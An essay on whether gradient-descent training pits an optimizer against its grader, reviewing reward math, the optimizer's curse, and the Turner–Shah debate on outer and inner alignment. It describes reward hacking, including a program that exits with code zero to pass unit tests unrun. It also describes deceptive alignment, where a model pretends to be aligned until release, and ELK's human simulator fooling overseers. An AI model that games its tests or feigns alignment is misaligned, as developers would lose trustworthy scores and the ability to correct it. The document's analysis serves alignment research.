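# Does training by gradient descent already set an optimizer against a grader?

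## Losses, graders and the dispute about robust grading

Most AI systems today get their behaviour from training rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers build a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers (its parameters), choose a way to score its output, and run an algorithm that changes the parameters to improve the scores. AI alignment is the study of how to get such systems to do what their designers intend. Much of the field has focused on the scoring, because a score is only a proxy for what the designers want, and a system trained hard enough to improve its score may end up scoring well without doing what they want.

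Some researchers conclude that designers need robust grading, meaning scoring that stays correct on every option a strong optimizer could find. Others think this need comes from one way of dividing up the alignment problem, and disappears if the problem isn't divided that way. Who is right depends a good deal on what training does to a network, so it helps to look at a single training step.

### One training step

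*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes the standard setup for training a language model to write programs. The model receives a problem $x$ from a pool and writes a candidate program $y$. Each of $K$ unit tests then runs the program on some input and compares its output with the expected one. The model's parameters, $\theta$, determine the probability that it writes each possible program for a given problem. This mapping from situations (here, problems) to probabilities of actions (programs) is the model's policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

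The grader is whatever assigns the score. Here it is the tests and the code that runs them; elsewhere it may be a formula, a second trained model or a person. A score that training tries to raise is a reward. If $s_k(y)$ is 1 when the program passes test $k$ and 0 when it fails, the conventional reward is all-or-nothing, and a gentler alternative pays by the fraction of tests passed:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y), \qquad R_{\text{rate}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y)$$

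A program that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0 under the first rule and 0.9 under the second.

Now the step itself. The model samples a program, and the grader runs it and returns $R$. The training software then computes a gradient, which lists for every parameter how fast the log-probability of that very program would rise if the parameter went up a little. Last, the software moves all the parameters a short way along the gradient, in proportion to the reward:

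$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that keeps the step small. This is the simplest policy-gradient method. Most versions used in practice subtract an average score from $R$, so that below-average programs become less likely.

A toy model shows the size of the effect. It has one parameter $z$, and it writes program A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and program B otherwise. Suppose $p$ is 1 per cent, and the model writes A, which passes. The gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p = 0.99$, so with a learning rate of 0.1, $z$ rises by 0.099 and the probability of A rises from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. If A had failed, $R$ would have been 0 and $z$ would not have changed. If the model had written B, the step would not have depended on A's score.

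Like a reward, a loss is a number computed from the model's output, but training aims to lower it rather than raise it. In the first and longest phase of a language model's training, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 0.11 for nine tenths. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small sample of data at each step. The reward update above is also gradient descent, on the loss $-R \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the sampled program. The reward multiplies the direction of change and is not an input to the model.

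An exploit is an output that the grader scores highly although it is not what the designers wanted. For example, a program can pass every unit test without solving the problem if it recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. A cruder exploit would work on the minimal grader printed in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That grader puts the candidate program and the tests in a temporary folder, runs them, and returns 1.0 if the test process ends with exit code zero and 0.0 otherwise. A candidate whose first line ends the process with exit code zero would score 1.0 before any test had run. The textbook presents the code as a teaching skeleton and calls for a hardened sandbox in real use, but a sandbox protects the machine and does little to keep the score accurate.

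According to *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026), the reward for code is reliable only when the test suite is complete and its expected outputs are trustworthy. Few real suites are complete, and *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) cites several studies in which models could game unit-test rewards that lacked deliberate safeguards. Practitioners choose graders with this risk in mind. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek used fixed rules, such as answer matching and code execution, for the reasoning stages of training its R1 model. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in those stages to prevent exploits during large-scale training, and added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety only in a later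 stage.

### Outer and inner alignment

The vocabulary for dividing the problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The person who searched for a good bottle cap design was an optimizer, but the cap is not, even though it keeps water in the bottle. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through parameters. The paper calls it the base optimizer and its loss or reward the base objective.

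The trained network may itself be an optimizer. If it is, for instance because it compares plans before acting, "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls it a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and calls what it searches for its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective gradient descent found that did well in training, and nobody writes it down.

The remaining problems are outer alignment, which means finding a base objective that captures what the programmers intend, and inner alignment, which means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. For the coding model, the outer question is whether passing the tests amounts to working software, and the inner question is whether the trained model aims at passing tests or at something else that coincided with passing them. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner problem with an agent that is rewarded for reaching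 the door of a maze, where every door in training is red. Reaching the door and reaching something red earn the same reward in training, so in a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may competently head for a red object instead of the door.

Both definitions center on the loss function. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger described one problem as aligning human goals with the loss function and the other as aligning the model's actual objective with the loss function. He later wrote of finding a loss such that a model that optimizes for it would be desirable. This leads almost directly to the demand for robust grading, because if the plan is to end up with a powerful agent that has the loss as its goal, the loss needs to score correctly everything that agent could think of.

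### Turner's objection

Alignment researcher Alex Turner criticizes this plan in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). As Turner reconstructs it, the plan is to write a loss function that very closely captures what we want, train the AI on that loss, and get the AI to care only about optimizing it. Turner thinks every part of this is either needlessly hard or rests on an unnecessary assumption.

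Turner is 95 per cent confident that real-world objectives will have inputs that score high for reasons unrelated to what the grader was meant to measure, because there are so many possible plans and the search would be so powerful. Researchers have failed to write down an objective that is safe to maximize, even for goals as simple as producing diamonds, or copying one strawberry and then doing nothing more. Turner reads these failures as a sign that the design is wrong, since simplifying the goal does not reduce the problem. The failures fit about equally well with the gloomier view that alignment is simply hard, and Turner grants that they seem at first to support it. The argument therefore depends on Turner's further claim that nobody needs such an objective.

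That claim depends on Turner's account of a loss function as a chisel that carves circuits into a network. The loss need not describe the trainer's goal, just as a chisel need not look like the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifted paws are not the goal, but rewarding them changes the dog's habits so that later treats can teach it to stand. The update formula supports this account in part, since $R$ enters only by scaling a change to the parameters. However, the formula does not settle which circuits a given series of rewards will produce. Turner identifies this problem, how to control the way a trained network generalizes, as the unsolved core of alignment. Turner does not entirely reject the older way of talking about loss, and for chess, where the rules determine who has won, is happy simply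 to reward wins.

The remaining objection is about what the trained agent should want. An agent that cares about evaluations of diamond production does not care about diamonds, and Turner sees no reason to expect it to produce them.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner illustrates this with a parable about a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She wants him to work hard and behave well, and she has two (unrealistic) options. She can make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour, in which case Turner calls him "evaluation-child". Or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well, in which case he is "value-child".

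At first, nobody can tell the boys apart. Then evaluation-child gets to know his mother better. She has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher when they involve time near him, so evaluation-child starts to choose those plans and works a little less. Once he is much cleverer, he studies her judgement as a mechanism. He finds that scribbling a strange sequence on a blackboard, with his head cocked at the right angle, would make his model of her produce a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine, so scribbling becomes the best plan he knows. Value-child might discover the same trick, but he would have no use for it, because he values hard work and scribbling is not hard work.

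Evaluation-child is a grader-optimizer, an agent whose main or only aim is a high output from some grader. An agent can be trained by a grader, or rate its own options, without being a grader-optimizer. For example, someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother today and picks the one that sounds most fun has used a rating, but wants the fun rather than the rating. The grader also need not exist physically. An agent could aim at the plan Albert Einstein would have rated highest, so this worry is separate from the worry that an AI will tamper with the machine computing its score. In the running example, a grader-optimizer looks for a program that this test suite will pass, while its counterpart looks for one that will work, and the same tests might have produced either agent.

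Turner cites people as the main evidence that the second kind of mind can exist. Human brains learn partly from an internal reward system, yet a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is plainly not maximizing that system's output. Turner counts this as about one bit of evidence, which should roughly double the odds against the outer/inner framing. That estimate seems fair, because humans are only one kind of learner and their brains differ in many ways from artificial networks.

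### The optimizer's curse

The damage that a grader-optimizer does to its grader has a milder relative in statistics. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006, in a paper on business decisions. Suppose option $i$ has true value $\mu_i$ and the grader reports $V_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ is zero on average. Each score is unbiased taken alone. The highest score is not, because picking the maximum favours options whose errors happened to be positive. If all the options are equally good, the errors decide the contest alone, and the winner is overrated on average by

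$$E\left[\max(\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n)\right].$$

In Smith and Winkler's example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates are drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The option with the highest estimate is overrated by 0.85 on average. For larger numbers of options, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an easily evaluated formula, $(0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4$, where $n$ is the number of options. By this formula, the option with the highest estimate is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations when there are 10 options, 3.2 when there are 1,000 and 4.9 when there are 1,000,000.

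Those figures are a worst case in one respect, because they assume the options are equally good, and real options differ in quality. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) recomputes the three-option case with the true values spaced apart. The expected disappointment falls to 0.54 at a spacing of one standard deviation and to 0.21 at two, where the highest-scoring option is the best one 92 per cent of the time.

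The growth is also slow. Having 100,000 times as many options only about triples the overrating, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ as a ceiling. But the growth is slow only because errors on a bell curve are hardly ever very large. Suppose instead that a grader is exactly right about all but one option in 10,000, and overrates that one by 100 points. Among equally good options, the best-scoring of 10 is overrated by about 0.1 points on average, and the best-scoring of 100,000 by almost the full 100. Exploits are more like this second kind of error. A test suite is right about nearly every program but completely wrong about one that shuts the tests down.

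If all the scores are equally noisy, the top-scoring option is still the best bet, though the chooser gets less than its score indicated. Overrating can lead to a bad choice when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One has an accurate label of 50, and the other nine have very unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so choosing the box with the highest label yields five fewer coins than choosing the accurately labelled one.

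Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each score towards what one expected beforehand, and to pull harder the less reliable the score is. If true values vary around a mean $m$ with variance $\tau^2$ and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the corrected estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V_i - m),$$

which halves the distance from the mean when the two variances are equal. The correction is only as good as those variances. A wide enough search will turn up options for which the assumed error was far too small, and the corrected score then becomes one more grader to exploit.

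A grader-optimizer that searches a large space of plans is fully exposed to the optimizer's curse, which is why Turner doesn't want such an agent. Turner also calls the worry about optimization pressure on the base objective "a red herring". One reply is that training already has this structure, with gradient descent as the optimizer and the loss or reward as the grader, whatever the finished agent wants. The counterargument is that strengthening what a model has already done differs from planning an attack on a grader. Both sides accept the arithmetic of the curse but disagree about whether training itself causes it.

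## The argument that training already has an optimizer and a grader

Written out as premises, the reply to Turner goes like this:

1. Training a capable system involves strong selection. Over many steps, it strengthens whatever computations produced well-scored outputs, until the system does things that hardly any setting of its parameters would produce by chance.
2. This selection follows the score. Once the engineers have chosen the network and the data, their intentions affect an update only through the number that the grader returns.
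3. The score differs somewhere from what the designers want.
4. So training pushes the system's outputs towards the places where the score is too high.

Nothing here mentions outer or inner alignment, or assumes that the trained system has goals. If the argument works, it works in any vocabulary.

The first two premises fit the training step for the coding model, and anyone who has seen a real test suite will grant the third. The conclusion needs more care, because of the word "somewhere". Let $W(x,y)$ be the score that the designers would give program $y$ if they could examine it fully, and let $D = R - W$ be the grader's error. Averaged over the programs that the model might write, the update is

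$$E[\Delta\theta] = \eta\,\nabla_\theta E[R] = \eta\,\nabla_\theta E[W] + \eta\,\nabla_\theta E[D].$$

One part of the update makes working programs more likely, and the other makes more likely the programs that the grader overrates. Each part is an average over programs sampled from the model, so a grading error affects the update in proportion to how often those programs benefit from it.

Suppose that on some problem the model writes a working program 10 per cent of the time, an exploit 1 per cent of the time and a failing program otherwise. It has one parameter for each kind of program, and raising a parameter makes that kind more likely. The working program and the exploit both pass the tests and get a reward of 1, while the failing program gets 0, so the average reward is 0.11. The expected gradient for each parameter is the probability of that kind of program times the difference between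 its reward and the average. This is 0.089 for the working program and 0.0089 for the exploit, so training raises both parameters but raises the working program's ten times as fast. On a harder problem, where the model writes a working program only 0.1 per cent of the time and an exploit still 1 per cent of the time, the exploit's gradient is ten times the working program's. An exploit that the model would write once in a trillion attempts has a gradient near zero on either problem.

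### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The premises therefore support the weak conclusion that a grader's errors matter on the outputs it scores in training. People often draw the stronger conclusion that training needs a grader robust to everything, but this requires a further premise, either that training will eventually reach every error or that the finished system will search for errors.

Turner accepts something close to the weak conclusion. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner accuses defenders of outer alignment of a "motte and bailey", advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Turner rejects the bold claim that designers need a reward signal that expresses what they want, that nothing can reasonably game, and that stays sensible far outside normal human experience. Turner accepts the modest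 claim that, other things being equal, it is better to reward an AI for doing good things and penalize it for doing bad ones.

The difference shows up in a deliberately crude scheme that Turner discusses, which rewards an AI whenever it makes its trainer smile. The strong conclusion implies that the scheme is hopeless, since there are many awful ways to make someone smile. Turner is less sure, because the scheme is doomed only if every likely sequence of rewarded smiles would fail to build values that include caring about people, and nobody knows whether that is so. The weak conclusion leads us to look at which smiles the trainer actually rewarded. Turner also mentions the objection that a scheme can fail even if nobody knows how it would.

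### Values that come out slightly wrong

Alignment researcher Rohin Shah made the fullest case for the reply in comments on Turner's essays. Shah starts from an AI's plans rather than from training steps, and argues that any AI that does useful things for us must have strongly selected plans, however it works inside. Every alignment proposal therefore needs a reason to think that this selection favours good outcomes over something else. In nearly all the proposals that Shah thinks might help, the reason is that what people know about what is good influences which plans the AI chooses.

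That description fits value-child too. His mother knows what is good and uses that knowledge to give him his values. Turner's parable assumes she succeeds, and Shah asks why she should. She might instead get "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

Turner replied that values don't need to be exactly right, and developed the point in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022). On this account, a person who values candy has thousands of small rules that influence decisions, such as "if I'm hungry and candy is obtainable, make getting some a subgoal". Someone who lost the rule about salivating at the word "candy" would still want candy. A grader whose ratings an agent tries to maximize is much more fragile, because one badly overrated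 plan is enough to ruin it.

Shah agreed that values need not be perfect, but thought missing rules were the wrong errors to worry about. A trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the plan that produced them, and so strengthen a preference for plans that produce pictures. Or the trainer might reward thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks, which led to diamonds at the time, and the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz. A mistaken value of this kind directs the agent's optimization, so nothing else in the agent holds it back.

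Shah's two diamond examples support different conclusions. In the pictures example, the grader gave a wrong score to something it was shown, which supports only the weak conclusion. In the quartz example, the trainer rewarded only thoughts that led to real diamonds, and the AI still learned the wrong lesson. Scoring the same results more accurately would not have helped, though showing the AI some quartz and giving it a low score might have. Shah's argument is therefore good evidence that instilling values can go wrong, but only some of these failures are failures of grading.

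Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made a similar point by asking whose idea of a diamond the AI pursues. A programmer wants diamonds as the programmer understands them. An AI of the kind Turner favours would pursue diamonds as the AI understands them, and a grader-optimizer would pursue diamonds as the grader understands them. Either understanding may differ from the programmer's, and if it does, it will seem to the programmer that the AI has found a loophole. Turner's design appears free of conflict only because the programmer is left out of the account, so Byrnes described the conflict as "just off-stage".

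After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to unclear writing, then narrowed the term "grader-optimizer" to its current definition. The change clarifies which agents Turner objects to, but it doesn't make the AI's idea of a diamond match the programmer's any better.

Turner has a better answer to the off-stage conflict in a footnote to *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*. If a parent likes latte and a child likes mocha, they want different things, but the child is not searching for drinks that rate higher by the child's standards than by the parent's. Turner grants that an AI devoted to paperclips would make plans that are bad for people, but attributes this to the AI's reasons for disempowering them rather than to the optimizer's curse. That is a fair reply to anyone who imagines the AI searching for its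 programmer's mistakes, but the four premises don't depend on such a search. The selection they describe happened earlier, when the rewards strengthened one idea of a diamond rather than another.

### The purpose of `backward`

The most direct exchange about gradient descent began with a program Turner had sketched for an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with a plan to do nothing, samples five changes to the plan, predicts what would happen, and keeps a change if a function called `diamondShard` scores the predicted result higher than before. It repeats this until no sampled change helps. Shah thought this looked very like a grader-optimizer, since the sampling step exists only to produce plans with a high `diamondShard` output.

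Turner answered with an analogy to PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. Programmers usually give the name `loss_fn` to the function that computes the loss, and a function called `backward` computes the gradient, which other code uses to change the parameters. By Shah's reasoning, the only point of `backward` is to produce parameter changes that lead to low outputs of `loss_fn`. Gradient descent even moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Turner asked why one shouldn't then describe optimizing the loss function's output as gradient descent's "main terminal motivation", evidently expecting the description to sound wrong. Shah replied that, apart from a qualification Turner had put in a footnote, the argument seemed right.

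Turner then argued that lowering the loss locally is an important part of how gradient descent works, but has very different properties from picking at random among all the parameter settings with the lowest possible loss. In the same way, improving a plan bit by bit is different from picking at random among the plans that a grader rates highest. Shah didn't see the great difference, and called the random pick a decent first-order approximation. Shah said the approximation fails when the one best setting lies in a deep, narrow valley surrounded by very high loss, and the low points that training can reach behave quite differently from that setting.

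Turner said that training does not reliably reach the lowest loss in practice, and that the details change the conclusions. Shah accepted most of the details but could not see which conclusion they changed. Shah argued that to show one kind of agent is safer than another, Turner had to consider the history of rewards that would produce each, but Turner's comparison took the finished agents as given.

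Both seem to be right about different errors. Turner reports that Shah likes to call the idea that training optimizes a network for reward the "Newtonian mechanics" of deep learning, and the step-by-step account its "quantum mechanics", which is more faithful but harder to reason with. Like Newtonian mechanics, the simpler account works well in some cases and fails in others. If the coding model often produces programs that print the expected answers, knowing that training raises the score is enough to predict what happens next. If the exploit lies across a valley of lower scores and the model has never sampled anything like it, the prediction depends on the details that the simpler account leaves out. The strong conclusion depends on exploits of this second kind, so Shah's acceptance of the analogy supports the weak conclusion much more than the strong one.

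### How an agent decides, and how training produces it

One commenter defended Turner against Shah by separating two questions:

- **Question A:** What kind of thinking do we want the agent to do?
- **Question B:** How do we get an agent that thinks that way?

The commenter argued that Turner's case against grader-optimizers is an answer to A. Turner had explicitly declined to say whether trainers should use graders, and the commenter thought that the best training methods probably would use them. For example, people can train an agent to do backflips by rating its attempts. The ratings shape the agent, but the trained agent just does backflips. It doesn't keep track of the raters or work out how to impress them, and nobody had to define a backflip precisely.

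On this defence, B is a problem for both approaches. A trainer who tries to instil values may produce an agent with the wrong ones, and a trainer who wants a grader-optimizer may equally end up with the wrong grader, or with an agent that doesn't pursue the grader's output. Grader-optimizers also have the problems Turner describes under A, which makes them the worse option.

Shah answered that we care about A and B together, and that proposals must be compared on both. The problem Turner finds with grader-optimizers under A also appears, in a slightly different form, with value-driven agents under B. People work constantly to make the agent's instilled goal match what they want, while the agent looks for plans that score well by that goal, including plans that score badly by theirs. When another participant suggested that two gaps between the AI and its designers must be worse than one, Shah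 said that it depends on the size of the gaps. Shah also saw an advantage for grader-optimizers. Trainers who instil a direct goal have to decide during training whether to reward diamonds or sapphires, whereas an evaluator that is still uncertain can give the highest rating to a plan for finding out.

Late in the discussion, Turner guessed at how hard each of them thought the various tasks were:

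| Task | Turner | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Getting grader-optimization into an agent (B) | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Getting chosen values into an agent (B) | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results from a grader-optimizer, once trained (A) | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Getting good results from a value-driven agent, once trained (A) | Hard | Hard |

Turner suggested that they mostly disagreed about the two rows marked B. If so, their long argument began with how an agent should make decisions and ended as a disagreement about what training is likely to produce.

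The defence also fits only some of Turner's essays, those about how agents choose between plans. But one of the main parts of *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* is about what loss functions do to networks, which is an answer to B. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* also involves training, since it proposes to produce a diamond-valuing AI by rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds. Somebody or something has to decide when it has collected one. Turner expects critics to complain that this hides the hard part, and challenges them to name the step at which the problem of grader-optimization returns, given that the earlier steps have worked. There may well be no such step, but Shah's doubts are about the earlier steps.

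Another commenter pressed Turner on what happens during those earlier steps. Training a real agent means grading it, and the grader will constantly receive inputs that are new to it. The commenter wanted the grader to correctly handle new inputs that follow naturally from the way the world works, such as an AI hiding a diamond from the system checking for it, along with more mundane problems like software that freezes for a few minutes or a cubic zirconium mistaken for a diamond. The commenter was not worried about imaginable inputs that have no coherent reason ever to occur, such as a sequence of flashing lights and clicks that brainwashes people into liking to kick puppies.

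Turner disagreed, and asked which difficult situations really needed correct rewards. In Turner's view, the grader's rewards matter only in situations that actually come up. But those situations include a frozen program and a misidentified stone. Both sides accept the weak conclusion, and neither defends the strong one. They disagree about how far beyond familiar cases a grader has to be reliable.

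### A definition that assumes perfect optimization

Hardly anyone in these exchanges defends the strong conclusion, but one source of it is a definition in Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). Under this definition, an objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned. Roughly, a model is intent aligned if it would do nothing we'd judge bad or dangerous when pursuing its apparent objective without mistakes. A footnote explains that, in this limit, the model has the best possible loss on every data point it ever encounters. In a comment from the same period, Hubinger wrote of "perfect optimization and unlimited data" and made clear that the data include everything the model encounters after its release.

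The minimal grader for code fails this definition, which requires all optimal models to be aligned. A model that began every program by ending the test process with exit code zero would be optimal, because it would earn the highest possible reward on every problem, but nobody would call it aligned. This exploit disqualifies the grader no matter how unlikely training is to produce such a model.

The definition therefore assumes the strong conclusion. If a deployed system behaves badly, either the behaviour would have scored well, or it would have scored badly and training failed to remove it. In the limit, training never fails in that way, so any bad behaviour must be behaviour that would have scored well. In practice, much also depends on which behaviours training strengthens and which it never reaches. Hubinger wanted a term for what an objective encourages in the abstract, and the limit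 is a reasonable choice for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to how accurate the grader in a particular training run has to be.

The limit is also hard to define. In the comments on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, one participant pointed out that a model can get perfect loss on a finite set of data by memorizing the answers, which doesn't seem like having good intentions. Another comment conceded that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment then "starts breaking down as a concept". Turner adds that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its own actions, the data depend on those actions. For example, a person who likes candy and has sworn off dentists will never collect reward data from a dentist's office, and it is unclear what unlimited data would mean for that person.

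Hubinger himself came to see a problem with the terms. In a 2021 passage that Turner quotes, he says "our biggest mistake" was to assume that alignment should start from an aligned loss function, which the trained model is then meant to optimize. He proposed that researchers instead tell "training stories", which describe the model they want and explain why training would produce that model rather than another. He still thought the older terms were good for cases where the trainers do want a model that optimizes a specified objective.

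One commenter saw a drawback to the change. Under the old terms, developers have to acknowledge the gap between the programmed objective and human values, because any philosopher can point it out. The commenter expected that, with training stories, more developers would say in some sophisticated way that their AI simply does what they meant it to do.

Hubinger later gave Turner a looser account privately, in which the reward describes a goal and the trained model should have that goal. Turner applied it to an AI that solves mazes with a gold coin at the end. The trainer watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button when the AI seems to have touched the coin. An AI could cheat this trainer by replacing the window with a convincing video display and touching a silver coin instead. But if training has produced an AI that cares about gold coins, it has no reason to do this. Turner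 wrote a version of Hubinger's probable reply, which Hubinger approved as a reasonable representation. According to that version, the trainer technically need not worry about such inputs but in practice should, because it will take more rewards to rule out an AI that also likes silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception.

### A training run described without the two terms

We can see what the division contributes by describing the coding model's training without it. Engineers start with a pretrained network and a pool of programming problems with tests. The network writes programs, the tests score them, and software changes the network's parameters to make high-scoring programs more likely. After many rounds, the engineers release the model to users, who bring it problems without tests.

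Several difficulties are still there:

- Some programs pass the tests without working, and when the model writes one, the update makes that program more likely.
- A model that aims at working software and a model that aims at passing tests can earn identical scores throughout training.
- Users will bring problems unlike the ones in the pool, where those two models may behave differently.
- Engineers can't always tell whether a program is correct, even when they read it.

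The reward no longer has to be the model's goal or describe the goal the engineers have in mind, so nobody has to find a reward that would be safe for a very powerful agent to pursue. Turner is right that this requirement belongs to a particular plan. However, the programs that pass without working are enough by themselves to support the weak conclusion, and the description includes them whatever they are called.

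One alternative to outer and inner alignment divides the problem into "reward specification", finding a way to score policies so that the near-optimal ones are desirable, and "adequate policy learning", finding a near-optimal policy. The scoring function must account for everything a policy would do, even in rare states that training never samples. A commenter objected that some policies would very probably do bad things and still score well. The proposal changes the terms but still calls for a near-optimal policy, so it needs a score that can withstand that much optimization, just as the older plan did.

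One commenter who endorsed the title of Turner's essay still found "outer misalignment" a useful name for a reward that sometimes fires when the AI is doing the wrong thing, which can only make matters worse. But the commenter saw no reason to look for separate, unrelated solutions to outer and inner alignment.

Hubinger now uses both terms in roughly this sense. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models don't generalize in misaligned ways. Both problems remained in the bare description of the coding run, and neither definition mentions perfect optimization or unlimited data. Hubinger judged in November 2025 that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, so the hard part of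 oversight had not yet arrived. But models had already generalized badly. In some cases they had learned exploits during training and then become misaligned much more broadly.

The threat that worries Hubinger most shows a limit to better grading. Suppose a company trains a model to run businesses over long periods. The training favours gathering resources and influence, since these help a business make money. Enough such training is likely to produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. Hubinger argues that most such agents would pretend to be aligned so that their goals survive until they are released. In early 2024 he gave this kind of misalignment a 20 to 25 per cent chance of being catastrophic. Once a model is pretending, it produces the outputs its designers want and earns high scores in training. The training then puts no pressure on its goals, which can be wrong even if the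 grader judges every output correctly.

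## Three ways a training signal reaches the model

Gradient descent can lower a loss, or raise a reward, in at least three ways, though both sides of this argument speak of it as one process. In supervised learning, the software compares the model's predictions with examples people collected beforehand. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the model produces something new and the grader returns a number for it. When the grader is itself a neural network, the software can also carry the gradient through the grader into the model. The claim that training pushes outputs towards a grader's errors means something different in each case.

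### Copying fixed examples

Supervised learning starts with $N$ pairs, each made up of an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, such as a stretch of text and the piece of text that came next. The usual loss, cross-entropy, averages minus the log-probability of the recorded label over all the pairs:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Each training step makes the recorded labels in a small sample of pairs more likely. For a model with one adjustable score per label, the average push on label $k$'s score is proportional to $q_k - p_k$, where $q_k$ is the label's share of the examples and $p_k$ is the probability the model gives it. The average push is zero when the two are equal.

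With unlimited data, the loss splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between the data and the model, and is zero only when they agree exactly. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the data.

Suppose a labeller marks 3 per cent of dog photos as cats, at random. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 3 per cent on dog photos has an average loss of 0.135. Raising that probability to 50 per cent increases the loss to 0.693, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent increases the loss to 0.208. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the labeller's error at the rate at which it occurs, not to exaggerate it.

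Systematic errors are worse, because a model can learn when to make them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the start of a video and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the answers for training the reporter, in cases simple enough for them to be confident.

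The designers want a "direct translator", a reporter that converts what the predictor has computed about the vault into human terms. They may instead get a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give different answers when, for example, a thief has put a screen in front of the camera that would fool a viewer but the predictor's computations reflect its presence.

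Suppose there are 1,000 training questions, a screen fools the labeller in 10 of them, and both reporters give their answers with 99 per cent confidence. The human simulator matches every recorded answer and has an average loss of 0.010. The direct translator gives the recorded answer only a 1 per cent probability in the 10 bad cases, which raises its average loss to 0.056. Training favours the human simulator because it makes the same errors as the labeller. Training copies the errors in these 10 cases, which were in the data from the start, but it does not search for new errors or create more videos with screens in them.

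Correcting the 10 labels would reverse the advantage, because the human simulator would then disagree with them. But if no training question includes a case that would fool a viewer, the two reporters give the same answers in training and have identical losses. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of them gradient descent would find, and they mostly leave labelling mistakes aside to focus on this harder case. They look for any plausible way a training strategy could fail, so they present the human simulator as a possibility to rule out and don't estimate how likely it is. Like Shah's quartz example, the human simulator is a failure of generalization that can occur even when every score in training is correct.

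Errors that a model copies from its labellers become more dangerous when something else optimizes against that model. In the vault example, the designers also train a model to predict people's judgements of the predicted videos, and software then searches for actions that this model rates highly. Some of those actions may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Supervised learning has copied the labeller's blind spot into a grader, and the search can find it. Engineers build many reward models in much the same way, by training a network to predict human judgements and then using its predictions as the reward.

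### Scoring what the model produces

In reinforcement learning, the examples come from the model. The quantity to raise is the average reward over everything the model might write, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. The reward for a given program doesn't depend on the parameters, only the program's probability does, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = E_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

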